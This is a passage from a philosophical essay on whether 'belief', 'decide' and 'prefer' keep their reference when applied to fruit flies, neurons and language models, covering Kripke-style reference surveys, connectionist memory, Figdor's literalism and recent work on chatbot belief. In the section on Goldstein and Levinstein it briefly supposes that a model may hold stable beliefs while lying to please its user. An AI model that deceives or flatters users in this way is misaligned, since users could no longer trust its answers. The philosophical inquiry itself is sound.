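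Bishop objected, in correspondence with Cohnitz, that we would then need some other way of knowing what exists in the great majority of cases, and arguments from reference could help only with the few remaining. Cohnitz answers that those few may be the ones philosophers care about. A more serious difficulty is that different sorts of words may refer in different ways. Mallon, Machery and colleagues note in *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009) that philosophers are willing to accept one theory for natural kind terms and another for words for artefacts. The success of a causal theory for "water" therefore supports a causal theory of "belief" only if belief is enough like a natural kind such as water, and Posłajko thinks it is more like an artefact such as a chair.

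Bishop also applied the principle to Priestley's gas. If "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen, then dephlogisticated air exists, and so, perhaps, do many other things that scientists have given up. Cohnitz sees no problem with this, because when the phrase refers to oxygen, saying that dephlogisticated air exists is saying that oxygen exists. The claim sounds false only because we hear the phrase in its other sense, as "air without phlogiston".

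The same goes for Lycan's conclusion. If "belief" refers to K states, "Beliefs exist" means that there are K states. An eliminativist could agree that there are K states but insist that nothing fits folk psychology's description of belief, and Lycan could accept both points. They would then agree about what is in people's heads and disagree only about whether to call it belief.

### Whose judgements about reference count?

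Philosophers usually test a theory of reference against what competent speakers would say about particular cases, as Kripke did with Gödel and Schmidt. Stich doubted that this method could settle what "belief" refers to if folk psychology is badly false. He had asked people whether Democritus, when he wrote about atoms, was referring to the same things as modern scientists, and whether Mendel was referring to the same things as modern geneticists. According to Cohnitz, Stich gave up after about a hundred responses because they agreed so little.

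Stich recommends another test, in which readers imagine scientists refuting the claims of a theory they accept, one after another, and ask at each stage whether the theory's main term still refers to anything. He found that most people often had no clear opinion by the time they imagined the theory to be seriously mistaken. If everyday ideas about reference don't determine an answer at that point, then "Beliefs do not exist" has no settled truth value in just the circumstances the eliminativist describes.

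Stich also worried that the relation we call reference is only one of many possible relations between words and things, and that we picked it out by historical accident. If so, it is unclear why anyone should care whether "belief" refers. Cohnitz replies that it may be a historical accident that "black hole" means what it does, but whether black holes exist is not an accident of that sort, and physicists have good reason to care about it. Stich later gave up his argument.

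Stich, Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon and Shaun Nichols published a more systematic study in 2004. They predicted that Westerners would be more likely to share Kripke's judgements, because psychologists had found that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things, and Westerners more on causes. They gave four short stories in English to 31 students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 at the University of Hong Kong. Two followed Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt, and two followed the case of Jonah, where the description associated with the name fits nobody.

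The students said whom the person in each story was talking about. An answer that agreed with the causal theory scored 1, and one that agreed with the description theory scored 0. With two stories of each type, a student could score from 0 to 2 on each. Cohnitz reports the averages:

| | Rutgers | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

About 57 per cent of the Rutgers students' answers to the Gödel stories agreed with Kripke, compared with about 32 per cent of the Hong Kong students' answers, a statistically significant difference. On the Jonah stories, the Hong Kong students agreed with Kripke slightly more often than the Rutgers students did, but that difference was not significant. Students within each group also disagreed a lot with one another. In one case, 45 per cent of the Rutgers students sided with the description theory.

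Mallon and colleagues argue that philosophers should stop inferring what exists from theories of reference. If speakers' judgements determine which theory is right, and those judgements vary, a different theory may be right for each group of speakers. "Beliefs exist" could then be true when Anna says it and false when Victor does, though neither had noticed any difference in how they use the word. Mallon and colleagues regard this as absurd.

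It is inconvenient, but Cohnitz does not think it absurd. People who suspect they are in this position can replace the disputed sentence with a clearer one, such as "Nothing fills the causal roles that folk psychology assigns to beliefs", and argue about that. In *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, Andow thinks that philosophers can keep using such judgements as evidence without accepting a separate theory for each group.

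Later researchers have questioned both the experiment and its relevance. Pinder concluded in 2016 that further experiments had shown the cultural difference to be reasonably robust, but that philosophers still disagreed about what followed from it. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, argue that judgements about Gödel and Schmidt have little bearing on the choice between the two theories.

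Cohnitz makes the narrower point that the students judged people's names, whereas "belief" is a general term. He adds that the eliminativist's case resembles the Jonah stories, because nothing is supposed to fit the description, and the two groups did not differ significantly on those stories. This is a good reply for human beliefs, but a machine could present something more like the Gödel case. It could have a state that fits folk psychology's description of belief perfectly but differs in kind from the human states to which people first applied the word. That state would correspond to Schmidt, who fits the description but is not the person first given the name. If people's judgements differ about Schmidt, they may also differ about such a machine, although the 2004 study didn't test that.

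Pinder's own reply doesn't depend on anyone's judgements about the Gödel case. Scientists often replace an everyday concept with a more precise one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. For example, the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto. Carnap wanted the new concept to be precise, fruitful, and similar to the old one in the respects that matter. Pinder argues that Churchland could propose, on these grounds, to use "belief" for whatever comes close enough to satisfying the laws of folk psychology. If nothing does, there are no beliefs in this sense.

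An obvious objection is that the argument is no longer about beliefs in the ordinary sense. Pinder responds that the ordinary sense is too imprecise for serious questions about how the mind is organised. He also concedes that a rival definition on which beliefs exist might turn out to be better, and that we should then conclude that they exist. This is a large concession, because whether beliefs exist now depends on which definition is most useful to psychology, and the theory of reference is just one of the things a definition stipulates.

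### Inspector Clouseau and the small network

This does not settle whether folk psychology is radically false. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described one way it could be. They argued that folk psychology takes beliefs to be separate states, each of which can have effects without the others.

In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is no longer running. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have used only the belief about the hotel, only the one about the train, or both, and there is usually a fact about which he used.

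Ramsey, Stich and Garon contrasted this with a small artificial neural network. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, and it learned to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They also trained another network on these sentences and a seventeenth. In both networks, the same connections helped to store all the sentences, so no sentence was stored in a separate place.

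An even smaller, invented network with two connections shows how this can happen. Each question is entered as a pair of numbers. The network multiplies each number by the strength of its own connection and adds the results. An output of 1 means "yes" and an output of 0 means "no". The question of whether the hotel is closed is entered as (1, 1), and the question of whether the train has stopped running is entered as (1, −1).

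| Connection strengths | Is the hotel closed? | Has the train stopped running? |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learns about the train: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, yes | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, no |
| Afterwards: 1 and 0 | 1 + 0 = 1, yes | 1 − 0 = 1, yes |

Learning about the train changes both connections, although the answer about the hotel stays the same. So we can't point to one connection as the stored fact about the train and the other as the stored fact about the hotel.

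Ramsey, Stich and Garon inferred that in a network that stores information this way, it makes no sense to ask which stored fact led to a given conclusion. They concluded that if human memory works like that, folk psychology is wrong about something central, but they did not claim to have shown that it does.

The invented network also suggests an objection, because it shows that facts can share all their connections and still be separable. Learning about the train added 0.5 to the first connection and subtracted 0.5 from the second. Together, these changes add nothing to the answer about the hotel (0.5 − 0.5 = 0) and add 1 to the answer about the train (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). An engineer could therefore insert or remove the fact about the train by itself, even though it has no connection of its own. However, the unwanted effects cancel out here because of the codes for the two questions, and nothing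 guarantees that this will happen in a larger network.

Andy Clark objected that we can identify which belief caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. Without her belief that there had been a car crash, for example, a woman would not have called an ambulance, but she would still have called one without her belief that cats have fur. Stich replied with the case of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning.

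Other critics deny that folk psychology makes any claim about how memory works. Bogdan (2015) regards it as a practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not as an early theory of the mind. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a science can fail to vindicate common sense without showing it to be false. Tables and chairs aren't among the basic objects of quantum physics, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Egan's comparison answers anyone who objects only that neuroscientists don't mention beliefs. It is less effective against Ramsey, Stich and Garon if they are right that common sense includes a claim about beliefs that networks of this kind would contradict. They may be right, since it does seem sensible for Clouseau's colleagues to ask what tipped him off.

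### What engineers would have to find out

A language model also stores what it learns in training in the strengths of its connections, so the same question arises of whether its stored facts act separately. Finding the connections that matter for one fact would not answer this, because the same connections may matter for many others. Suppose a model has learned one fact about Clouseau's hotel and another about the train, and infers that the butler is lying. Engineers would need to remove each fact alone, then both together, and check each time whether the model still drew the conclusion and whether its answers on other subjects had changed. If the model still drew the conclusion without either one of the facts but not without both, and nothing else changed, the facts would be separable. The engineers would still have to trace the model's activity during the original inference to learn which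 fact it had used.

The answer wouldn't necessarily apply to the route-planning model's information about the bridge, because the probe found that information in the model's temporary activity rather than in its connections. The delivery agent is a simpler case. Anyone can delete the sentence in its file without touching the rest, so in this respect it may fit folk psychology better than people do.

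Suppose the engineers found that a language model's stored facts do not act separately. On a description theory that makes separate action essential to belief, those stored facts would not be beliefs. But if human memory turned out to work the same way, people's long-term memories would not be beliefs either, and the finding would give no reason to treat the model differently. On a causal theory, samples of human belief fix what "belief" refers to. If those samples don't act separately, separate action can't be essential to belief, and its absence in the model would not count against the model having beliefs.

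The engineers therefore could not tell whether the model had beliefs just from a theory of reference and a thorough study of the model. They would also need to know how human memory works. On the description theory, they would have to decide which parts of folk psychology a belief must satisfy. On the causal theory, they would have to decide which of the kinds found in people the word "belief" names. They would need to do this even if someone proved that beliefs exist, since Lycan could be right that people have beliefs while no existing machine has any.

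## Psychological words applied to neurons, plants and flies

Biologists regularly apply psychological words to things that hardly anyone thinks have minds. In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wrote that a cell in the visual system preferred a slit of a certain width and orientation. Schwitzgebel (2015) quotes their sentence in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* and notes that neuroscientists have made such claims for decades. Other scientists write that plants and fruit flies make decisions, that earthworms learn and that bacteria converse. If "decide" keeps its reference when applied to a fly, "believe" might too when applied to a machine.

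### What literalism claims

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that the biologists' words keep their reference. She calls this view literalism. As she explains in *1. The Problem*, it holds that scientists mean the words literally and that the words refer to the same capacities in humans and nonhumans. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, "mouse" is a literal word for the device on a desk, but in that use it doesn't refer to a rodent.

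Literalism is a claim about how to interpret scientists' reports, and the reports may still be false. Figdor allows in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the science may be bad and that humans may be the only creatures with psychological capacities. In that case, "Fruit flies make decisions" would be a false statement about deciding, just as a report of water on a dry planet would be a false statement about water.

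Literalism is also neutral between theories of the mind. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor says that a literalist may even hold that psychological words refer only to patterns of behaviour, as long as she holds this about people too. Anna and Victor both meet this condition, since each applies the same test to the driver and the route-planning model. Literalism therefore can't settle their argument, because it only rules out using one test for people and another for machines.

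Figdor thinks psychological words are changing as "gold" did when chemists stopped relying on colour and weight to identify it. People learned what vision is from their own case, but they accept that a mantis shrimp really sees even though its eyes are very different from theirs. She expects the same to happen with "decide" and "prefer". She had argued in a 2017 paper that verbs extend to new subjects more easily than nouns do, since "jump" can apply to a flea as well as a cat, while "cat" can't apply to a flea.

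### One model, two species

Some of the evidence for applying psychological words to nonhumans comes from similarities in behaviour or ancestry. Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, puts more weight on mathematical models that scientists developed for one subject and then found to fit another. Her main example is Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, which he first developed with data from people making simple choices, such as pressing one key if two images match and another if they don't.

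The model divides a person's response time into the time she takes to decide and the time for everything else, such as seeing the images and moving her finger. While she is deciding, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. The drift is the average rate at which the evidence builds up.

In a simplified version, a count starts at zero. At each step, a piece of evidence moves the count one place towards the right answer, with probability p, or one place towards the wrong answer. The decision comes when the count reaches a or −a. The chance of a correct decision, P, is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵃ), and the average number of steps is a(2P − 1)/(2p − 1).

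| Evidence | Threshold (a) | Correct decisions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (p = 0.6) | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| Clear (p = 0.6) | 5 | 88% | 19.2 |
| Faint (p = 0.55) | 3 | 65% | 8.8 |
| Faint (p = 0.55) | 5 | 73% | 23.2 |
| Faint (p = 0.55) | 6 | 77% | 32.3 |

A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. At the same threshold, fainter evidence makes them slower and less accurate. People show both effects.

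In 2014 DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck applied the model to fruit flies. They trained flies to choose the stronger of two odours, then varied the concentrations and recorded what the flies did (Drayson 2020, *Why I am not a Literalist*). When the concentrations were closer, evidence built up more slowly and the flies made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

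The first and last rows of the table show one way this could happen. If evidence builds up more slowly but the threshold is higher, accuracy stays at 77 per cent while the decision takes four times as long. But a fly that decided at the normal speed and was slow to move would also respond late with the same accuracy. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by varying the difficulty of the choice, because slow movement should add about the same delay to easy and hard choices.

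Figdor's argument from this success resembles a familiar argument that other people have minds. It runs roughly as follows:

1. My choices come from a process of decision-making.
2. Scientists have a mathematical model of that process, and it fits the choices of others as well as mine.
3. Either the model describes decision-making in the others too, or I am an exception and its terms need a different interpretation for them.
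4. The first hypothesis is better, because it explains all the cases in the same way.
5. So the others probably make decisions too.

Anyone who accepts this when "the others" are people needs a reason to reject it when they are flies. Figdor adds that researchers can choose where to try a model but can't make it fit without distorting the data. A good fit is therefore evidence that doesn't depend on how much a fly looks or acts like a person. She argues similarly about neurons, using a model in which animals learn from differences between what they expect and what they get.

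### Metaphor, technical term or older sense

Some philosophers think biologists use these words as metaphors. A person's preferences work together with her beliefs and other desires. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post described his dog Toby, who prefers hamburger but eats dog food because he expects a correction if he steals from the counter. It makes no sense to explain a neuron's behavior this way. Another reader pointed out that chemists say atoms "prefer" to have eight electrons in their outer shell, and presumably nobody thinks atoms want anything.

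Figdor replied under the post that nobody had taken Hubel and Wiesel to be speaking metaphorically when they described their data. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, reports her further reply that the usual tests for metaphor are inconclusive, because they either give no clear result or rely on the disputed assumption that the words have a specifically human meaning. This is a fair answer about what the scientists intended, but a word can be used literally and still have changed its reference, as the chemists' "prefer" seems to have done.

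According to the technical reading, scientists have given the words new references. Physicists did this with "work", so that someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. Similarly, "This neuron prefers vertical slits" may mean only that the neuron fires fastest when the slit is vertical. Another of Schwitzgebel's readers said neuroscientists could drop "prefers" and show a graph of how the cell responds to different stimuli.

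Figdor considers this the strongest alternative to literalism. In the first version, the words refer only to behaviour when scientists use them of nonhumans. In the second, they refer to a weaker relative of the human capacity. She objects that neither version gives a good reason for treating humans differently. If the same model fits the fly's results and the student's, the first version gives no good reason for "decide" to refer only to behaviour in the fly but to something more in the student. The second version assumes that the human capacity is the standard, though nobody thinks a shrimp's vision is defective because it isn't like ours.

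Her objection is more convincing for "decide" than for "prefer". The drift-diffusion model describes something the fly and the student have in common, but a graph of a neuron's responses captures everything Hubel and Wiesel meant by "prefer", and it would leave out most of what people mean by Toby's preference for hamburger. The right reading may therefore differ from word to word. Schwitzgebel similarly says that each psychological word has its own range, so that "seek" and "learn" may apply very widely and "confess" perhaps only to humans.

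Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of these uses simply extend senses the words already had, which may be behavioural. A gardener who writes that ash trees prefer moist soil, for example, means that they grow well in it, and she can say this without coining a technical term or discovering anything about the minds of trees. If biologists are doing the same, their usage is not evidence of the conceptual change that Figdor describes.

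The behavioural reading can accept that the reference is the same. If "choose" has an old sense that means only taking one of several options, then in that sense the word refers to the same thing in flies and students. But this would tell us little about the sense in which a student chooses a career. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, raises a related worry that the models were already highly abstract when psychologists applied them to people, so "decision" may have lost its everyday sense before anyone applied it to flies. Scientists would then have extended a thin scientific concept from one species to another, rather than the everyday concept.

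Figdor answers such worries by arguing that the everyday concept of deciding includes much that is peculiar to humans and inessential to deciding itself. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), she also rejects Machery's alternative and concludes that her view is stronger for having faced its critics. The disagreement is then about which features of human decisions are essential, and the biologists' choice of words can't settle that.

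### Does the same equation mean the same capacity?

Engineers can use equations for the flow of liquids to predict the flow of traffic. Drayson points out that this doesn't make traffic a liquid, and asks why a fly should count as a decision-maker just because a model of decisions fits it. One of Figdor's own examples raises the same question. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, and economists have applied them to wages and jobs, but nobody has concluded that wages and jobs are literally predator and prey.

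The simplified decision model also fits a gambling game. Two players start with three coins each. They toss a biased coin that favours one of them 60 per cent of the time, and the loser of each toss hands over a coin. The favoured player ends up with all six coins in 77 per cent of games, after an average of 8.1 tosses, matching the first row of the table. Yet the game doesn't weigh evidence or decide anything. The equation shows that the game and the decision share a pattern, but whether they share a capacity depends on what is being counted.

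Figdor accepts that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water made decisions, but she says scientists would have legitimate reasons to deny that it did. Drayson replies that scientists may have such reasons for flies too. She says two kinds of model of human decision-making haven't worked for flies: those that describe a person identifying a goal, retrieving options from memory and selecting a rule for comparing them, and those that link choices to activity in a particular part of the brain.

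Figdor thinks models of this sort take an ideally rational and very complicated human thinker as the standard for everyone else. Drayson finds this unconvincing, because the first kind describes information processing that a computer could in principle do, and because the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of people. She is right about the second point, but the failure of the richer models isn't decisive either. A goalkeeper who dives to the left has decided which way to go, even if he retrieved no options from memory.

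García Rodríguez objects that the model's success can't show that flies make decisions. If we already grant that they do, its success is good evidence that they decide by accumulating evidence, as people do. Figdor writes in her book that the researchers wanted to know whether the mutation affected the flies' decision-making, not whether flies make decisions. In *Reply to Figdor* (2020), García Rodríguez reports her answer that the argument rests mainly on scientific practice, and that scientists who extend a model are entitled to assume that the flies are doing something cognitive. He responds that scientists may assume this for their own purposes, but a philosopher who asks where the word properly applies may not.

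Researchers could partly fill this gap by looking inside the fly. Suppose they found a state in its brain that grew as evidence about the odours came in and triggered a turn at a certain level. Suppose also that artificially raising or lowering this state changed the fly's choices as the model predicts. This state would then do the job of the count, which the coins in the gambling game do not do. The FoxP result suggests that such a state may exist, since the model's quantities seem to depend on something in the fly that a gene can alter. But people with mutations in the related human gene have motor and speech disorders, so the gene's effect on flies might have more to do with movement than with deciding.

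Even a complete match would not settle what "decide" refers to. The human states we call decisions belong to several kinds at once, as human beliefs do, and the fly's states might belong to only one of them. The literalist would still have to show that "decide" names that kind.

### What a critic would have to show

Figdor asks her critics for a principled, non-circular way to separate the creatures a word applies to from those it doesn't. "Flies can't decide because they aren't enough like us" fails this test. A critic needs to identify a feature that can be described without naming a species and that explains something about human decisions that the shared model leaves out. The critic also needs a reason to think that deciding requires this feature, not just that humans happen to have it when they decide.

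The chapter *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* tries to draw such a line for "perceive". It grants that plants sense in much the same way as animals, but says that a creature perceives a thing only if it senses the thing as distinct from itself. A plant that met this condition would perceive, so plants aren't excluded by definition. For "decide", a critic might propose that a decision-maker must be able to change its choice in light of its other goals. Researchers could then test whether flies can do this, and the critic would have to accept the result even if flies passed and newborn babies failed.

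A literalist also needs a boundary, because she wants to count the fly as a decision-maker and exclude the body of water. García Rodríguez suggests that psychological words may work without a strict one. Apples are typical fruits and cucumbers are not, but cucumbers are still fruits because they have some of the features on an open-ended list. Flies might be decision-makers in the same way. Figdor says this is compatible with literalism, since she doesn't believe psychological kinds have essences. But García Rodríguez's list includes fitting a mathematical model, and he says having any of the listed features is enough for a process to count as cognitive. Unless he restricts that feature, the coin game might count as cognitive too.

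In *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), Schwitzgebel argues against the assumption that a thing has either a whole set of psychological properties, including feelings, preferences and understanding, or none of them. If these can occur separately, a neuron's lack of feelings is no reason to deny that it has preferences. Figdor describes Schwitzgebel's commentary as mainly supportive, but he doesn't know whether the linguistic evidence will support her view of "prefer". In an earlier version, *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019), he also supports using psychological words broadly only if her picture of the living world is scientifically correct.

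His point also limits what literalists can infer, because if an organism can have some psychological properties without others, a fly that makes decisions might have no beliefs. Figdor's two main models concern deciding and learning. Even if she is right about both, extending her argument to "believe" would require a model of belief.

### From organisms to machines

Figdor confined her 2018 argument to living things, but said that this restriction was empirical rather than conceptual and that advances in artificial intelligence might well make it temporary. Schwitzgebel, answering a reader in 2019, also saw no need to limit mentality to biological things. Figdor's *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* (2026) discusses claims about possible AI consciousness, within an account that relates kinds of minds to evolutionary descent. Whether a machine could be conscious is a different question from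 whether a shared model shows that it decides or believes, so the extension of her 2018 argument to AI remains untested.

Literalism would be harder to test on machines than on flies. The fly data were impressive partly because nobody could make a fly behave as the equations predict, but an engineer can make a machine do so. A ten-line program that carries out the steps in the simplified model would fit it perfectly, and so would a slightly longer one that controlled a toy fly. A reader of Figdor's post objected that someone could build a device to match the fruit fly's results. Figdor had not argued for or against mental states in such devices, but a literalist who wanted to include machines would have to say whether this device decides.

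A language model is a more complicated case because nobody programs it to follow the drift-diffusion equations. Researchers could give it harder and easier choices and count the tokens it writes before answering, as a rough substitute for response time. But people write more about hard choices than easy ones, so a model trained on their text might reproduce the human pattern by imitation. A good fit would be stronger evidence if the model also showed the pattern in a task its training text didn't describe, and if altering its internal activity changed its speed and accuracy as the equations predict.

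## "Belief" applied to language models

Researchers who test language models write about what the models believe, know and are confident of, much as biologists write about what flies decide. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to these models. Someone who thinks a bridge is 75 per cent likely to be closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is closed.

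Keeling and Street consider two other things researchers might mean when they say that a model is 75 per cent confident. They might mean the probability that the model gives to the next token, but researchers also write about a model's confidence in claims that aren't about tokens, such as who directed a film. Or they might just want a useful number to attach to each answer, whatever produces it. Such a number is useful if it is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the claims a model rates at 80 per cent are true. But some of these researchers say that they want honest models, and warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. They would have no reason to give this warning if they only wanted a useful number.

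One research group compares language models to students in an exam, who can give the same answer with different levels of confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that when researchers attribute confidence to models, they mean the kind of mental state that people have, not a similar state that deserves another name, such as "schmedence".

As with Figdor's literalism, researchers can mean that a model has the kind of state people have and still be wrong. Keeling and Street find the evidence that models have credences inconclusive, so a sceptic about model credences can accept their account of what "confident" refers to. But a researcher who means "the kind of state people have" hasn't specified which kind, and human beliefs are of several kinds.

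### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that people who talk about chatbots are often playing a game of make-believe. His best-known example is ELIZA, a simple program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist. It repeated what people typed and asked them questions about it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such reactions were delusions. Mallory doubts this, because someone who really believed the program was an intelligent being might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks she was playing along, like a theatregoer who fears for a character.

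On his view, a chatbot is a character in a game of make-believe, and its words have meaning only within the game. "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false but a useful way to tell someone when the film starts. Similarly, a person can explain where the town of Crotone is by saying it lies on the arch of the Italian boot.

Mallory writes about what chatbots say, but if we extend his view to belief, "The model believes that the bridge is closed" is true only within the game of make-believe. The word "believes" would still refer to whatever it refers to in people, just as "detective" has its usual meaning in the Sherlock Holmes stories. A fictionalist could therefore accept either Anna's or Victor's theory of belief and deny only that the model really has that state.

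His opponents can accept that too, but they disagree with him about what speakers are doing. An engineer who runs an experiment to measure a model's confidence, and would withdraw her claim if the experiment failed, doesn't seem to be pretending. A driver who says the assistant thinks he is on a bicycle may well be pretending. Mallory allows that some people sincerely mistake chatbots for persons, so his account probably fits some speakers better than others.

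### The word's natural home

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan worries more about people who don't realise they are speaking loosely. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines Alice asking which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and a simple chatbot both answer "Burundi", but Shanahan argues that only Bob really knows it.

Shanahan considered the trained network separately from the chatbot built around it. The network only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. One could say it "knows" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. In the same sense, it "knows" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known. Shanahan allowed that the network stores knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia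 does. A larger system built around the network could in principle have beliefs about the world, but only if it could update them on evidence from the world, which the simple chatbot could not do.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he did not mean that a system that predicts tokens can never have beliefs, as some readers thought. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures who find things out and then behave differently, such as a person who wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and reports back. A chatbot confined to text cannot go and look. The need for caution lessens as engineers add images, web searches, the ability to run programs and finally a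 body.

Shanahan takes no position on what "belief" refers to. He asks whether the word will mislead, which is a matter of degree. Victor could accept Shanahan's advice and keep his own theory, since the word may mislead the company's manager even when what he says with it is true.

Victor would find it harder to accept the earlier requirement, that a believer must be able to update on evidence from the world, if it limits what "belief" applies to. The requirement also excludes fewer systems than it did in 2022. For example, a delivery agent that reaches the bridge, detects a barrier and corrects its file does much the same as the person with the pot.

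### Representation, action and observation

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly all theories of belief explain it by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They ask whether language models have both, without choosing between the theories.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In another test, the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total. The network played these games just as well, so it had not simply memorised games.

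Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to credit the model with a steady view of the world. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes lie. Agents that plan, write and test software over many steps are better evidence of dispositions to act. But users set these agents' goals, and the agents start each session with no memory of the last.

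On this approach, "belief" refers to a state that both represents the world and guides action. Anna and Victor could agree that human beliefs do both, but each would consider only one of the two essential. The approach counts against Victor in the bridge case, because what his probe found doesn't guide the routes. He could reply that the model is lying to please the driver, but a route to a closed bridge is unlikely to do that.

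Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understood a question, and deny that their argument depends on functionalism. They also reject two common objections. They argue that showing that a model predicts text does not show that this is all it does, just as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player does not show that he is only a basketball player. They also argue that strange mistakes do not show that a model has no mind, because children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that children have thoughts.

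On their view, we can recognise beliefs without first defining "belief", so a sceptic can accept that the word has its everyday reference. The dispute is over whether such observations are reliable for chatbots. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that ELIZA gave people a similar impression, and that a more capable model may only strengthen it. This is a good reason to want other evidence, but it doesn't show the impression is false.

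Cappelen and Dever also reject studying a model's inner workings as a way to discover its mental states, so they would presumably go by the route-planning model's answers and say that it believes the bridge is open. Victor goes by the probe and says that it believes the bridge is closed.

Freire and colleagues are much more sceptical. They find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. They cite researchers who deny that models have genuine beliefs, and point out that a probe can extract information the model doesn't use. They add that models acquire their representations by predicting text, not by acting in the world, taking part in social life or trying to find out what is true.

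Much of Freire and colleagues' case concerns knowledge and understanding "in the human sense". Models know nothing if "know" refers only to a state with a human sort of history, but they might have their own variety of knowledge if it refers to a wider kind that includes the human variety. Most defenders of belief in models can agree that models lack the human variety. The objection about whether models use what probes find has to be checked model by model, since Freire and colleagues themselves report that the Othello network's behaviour changed when Li and colleagues altered its representation of the board.

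### Common usage as evidence

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find out which kind "belief" names. Their position, which they call modest inflationism, allows some attributions of mental states to language models, but not of every mental state that people have.

They start from the fact that people readily say that chatbots believe and want things. They treat this usage as evidence about what the words mean, though other evidence can defeat it. If two theories of belief are otherwise equally good, the one on which more of these statements are true has an advantage. Anyone who prefers the other theory should explain why so many people are mistaken.

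Grzankowski and colleagues compare "belief" to the word "plant". Biologists have found that kelp is not a plant, so ordinary usage can be wrong. But Grzankowski and colleagues think usage still shows roughly how broad a kind to look for. They say Viridiplantae, the group of all green plants, fits the word better than narrower groups such as Chlorophyta or Streptophyta, which would leave out too many of the things we call plants. In the same way, if people apply "belief" to chatbots, we should look for a kind broad enough to include chatbots.

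The example is less helpful than it looks, because ordinary usage of "plant" hardly favours Viridiplantae over Streptophyta. Streptophyta includes all land plants, from mosses to oaks, and so nearly everything that most people call a plant. Ordinary usage does rule out Chlorophyta, which consists of green algae such as sea lettuce. To choose between Viridiplantae and Streptophyta, we would have to ask whether people call sea lettuce a plant, and most people seldom have reason to classify it.

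"Belief" presents the same difficulty. People apply the word mostly to one another and to animals, and those uses fit both a kind that includes chatbots and a kind that excludes them. Only its application to chatbots favours the wider kind, and critics think that application is mistaken.

We therefore need some way to tell whether chatbots' states are like sea lettuce, which a good theory might count as a plant, or like kelp, which it should not. Kelp is so distantly related to green plants that any branch of the family tree containing both also contains many things that nobody calls plants. Similarly, chatbots' states should not count as beliefs if every kind that includes both them and human beliefs also includes the contents of encyclopedias.

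### Could mistakes change what "belief" refers to?

When people say that a chatbot believes something, their usage is evidence that chatbots can have beliefs only if they mean it literally. A child who says that her doll is hungry gives us no reason to think that dolls can be hungry. If Mallory is right that many chatbot users are also engaged in make-believe, their remarks are no better evidence than hers. Grzankowski and colleagues follow Keeling and Street in reading such remarks literally unless someone offers a better interpretation, but Keeling and Street argued for this only for remarks by researchers.

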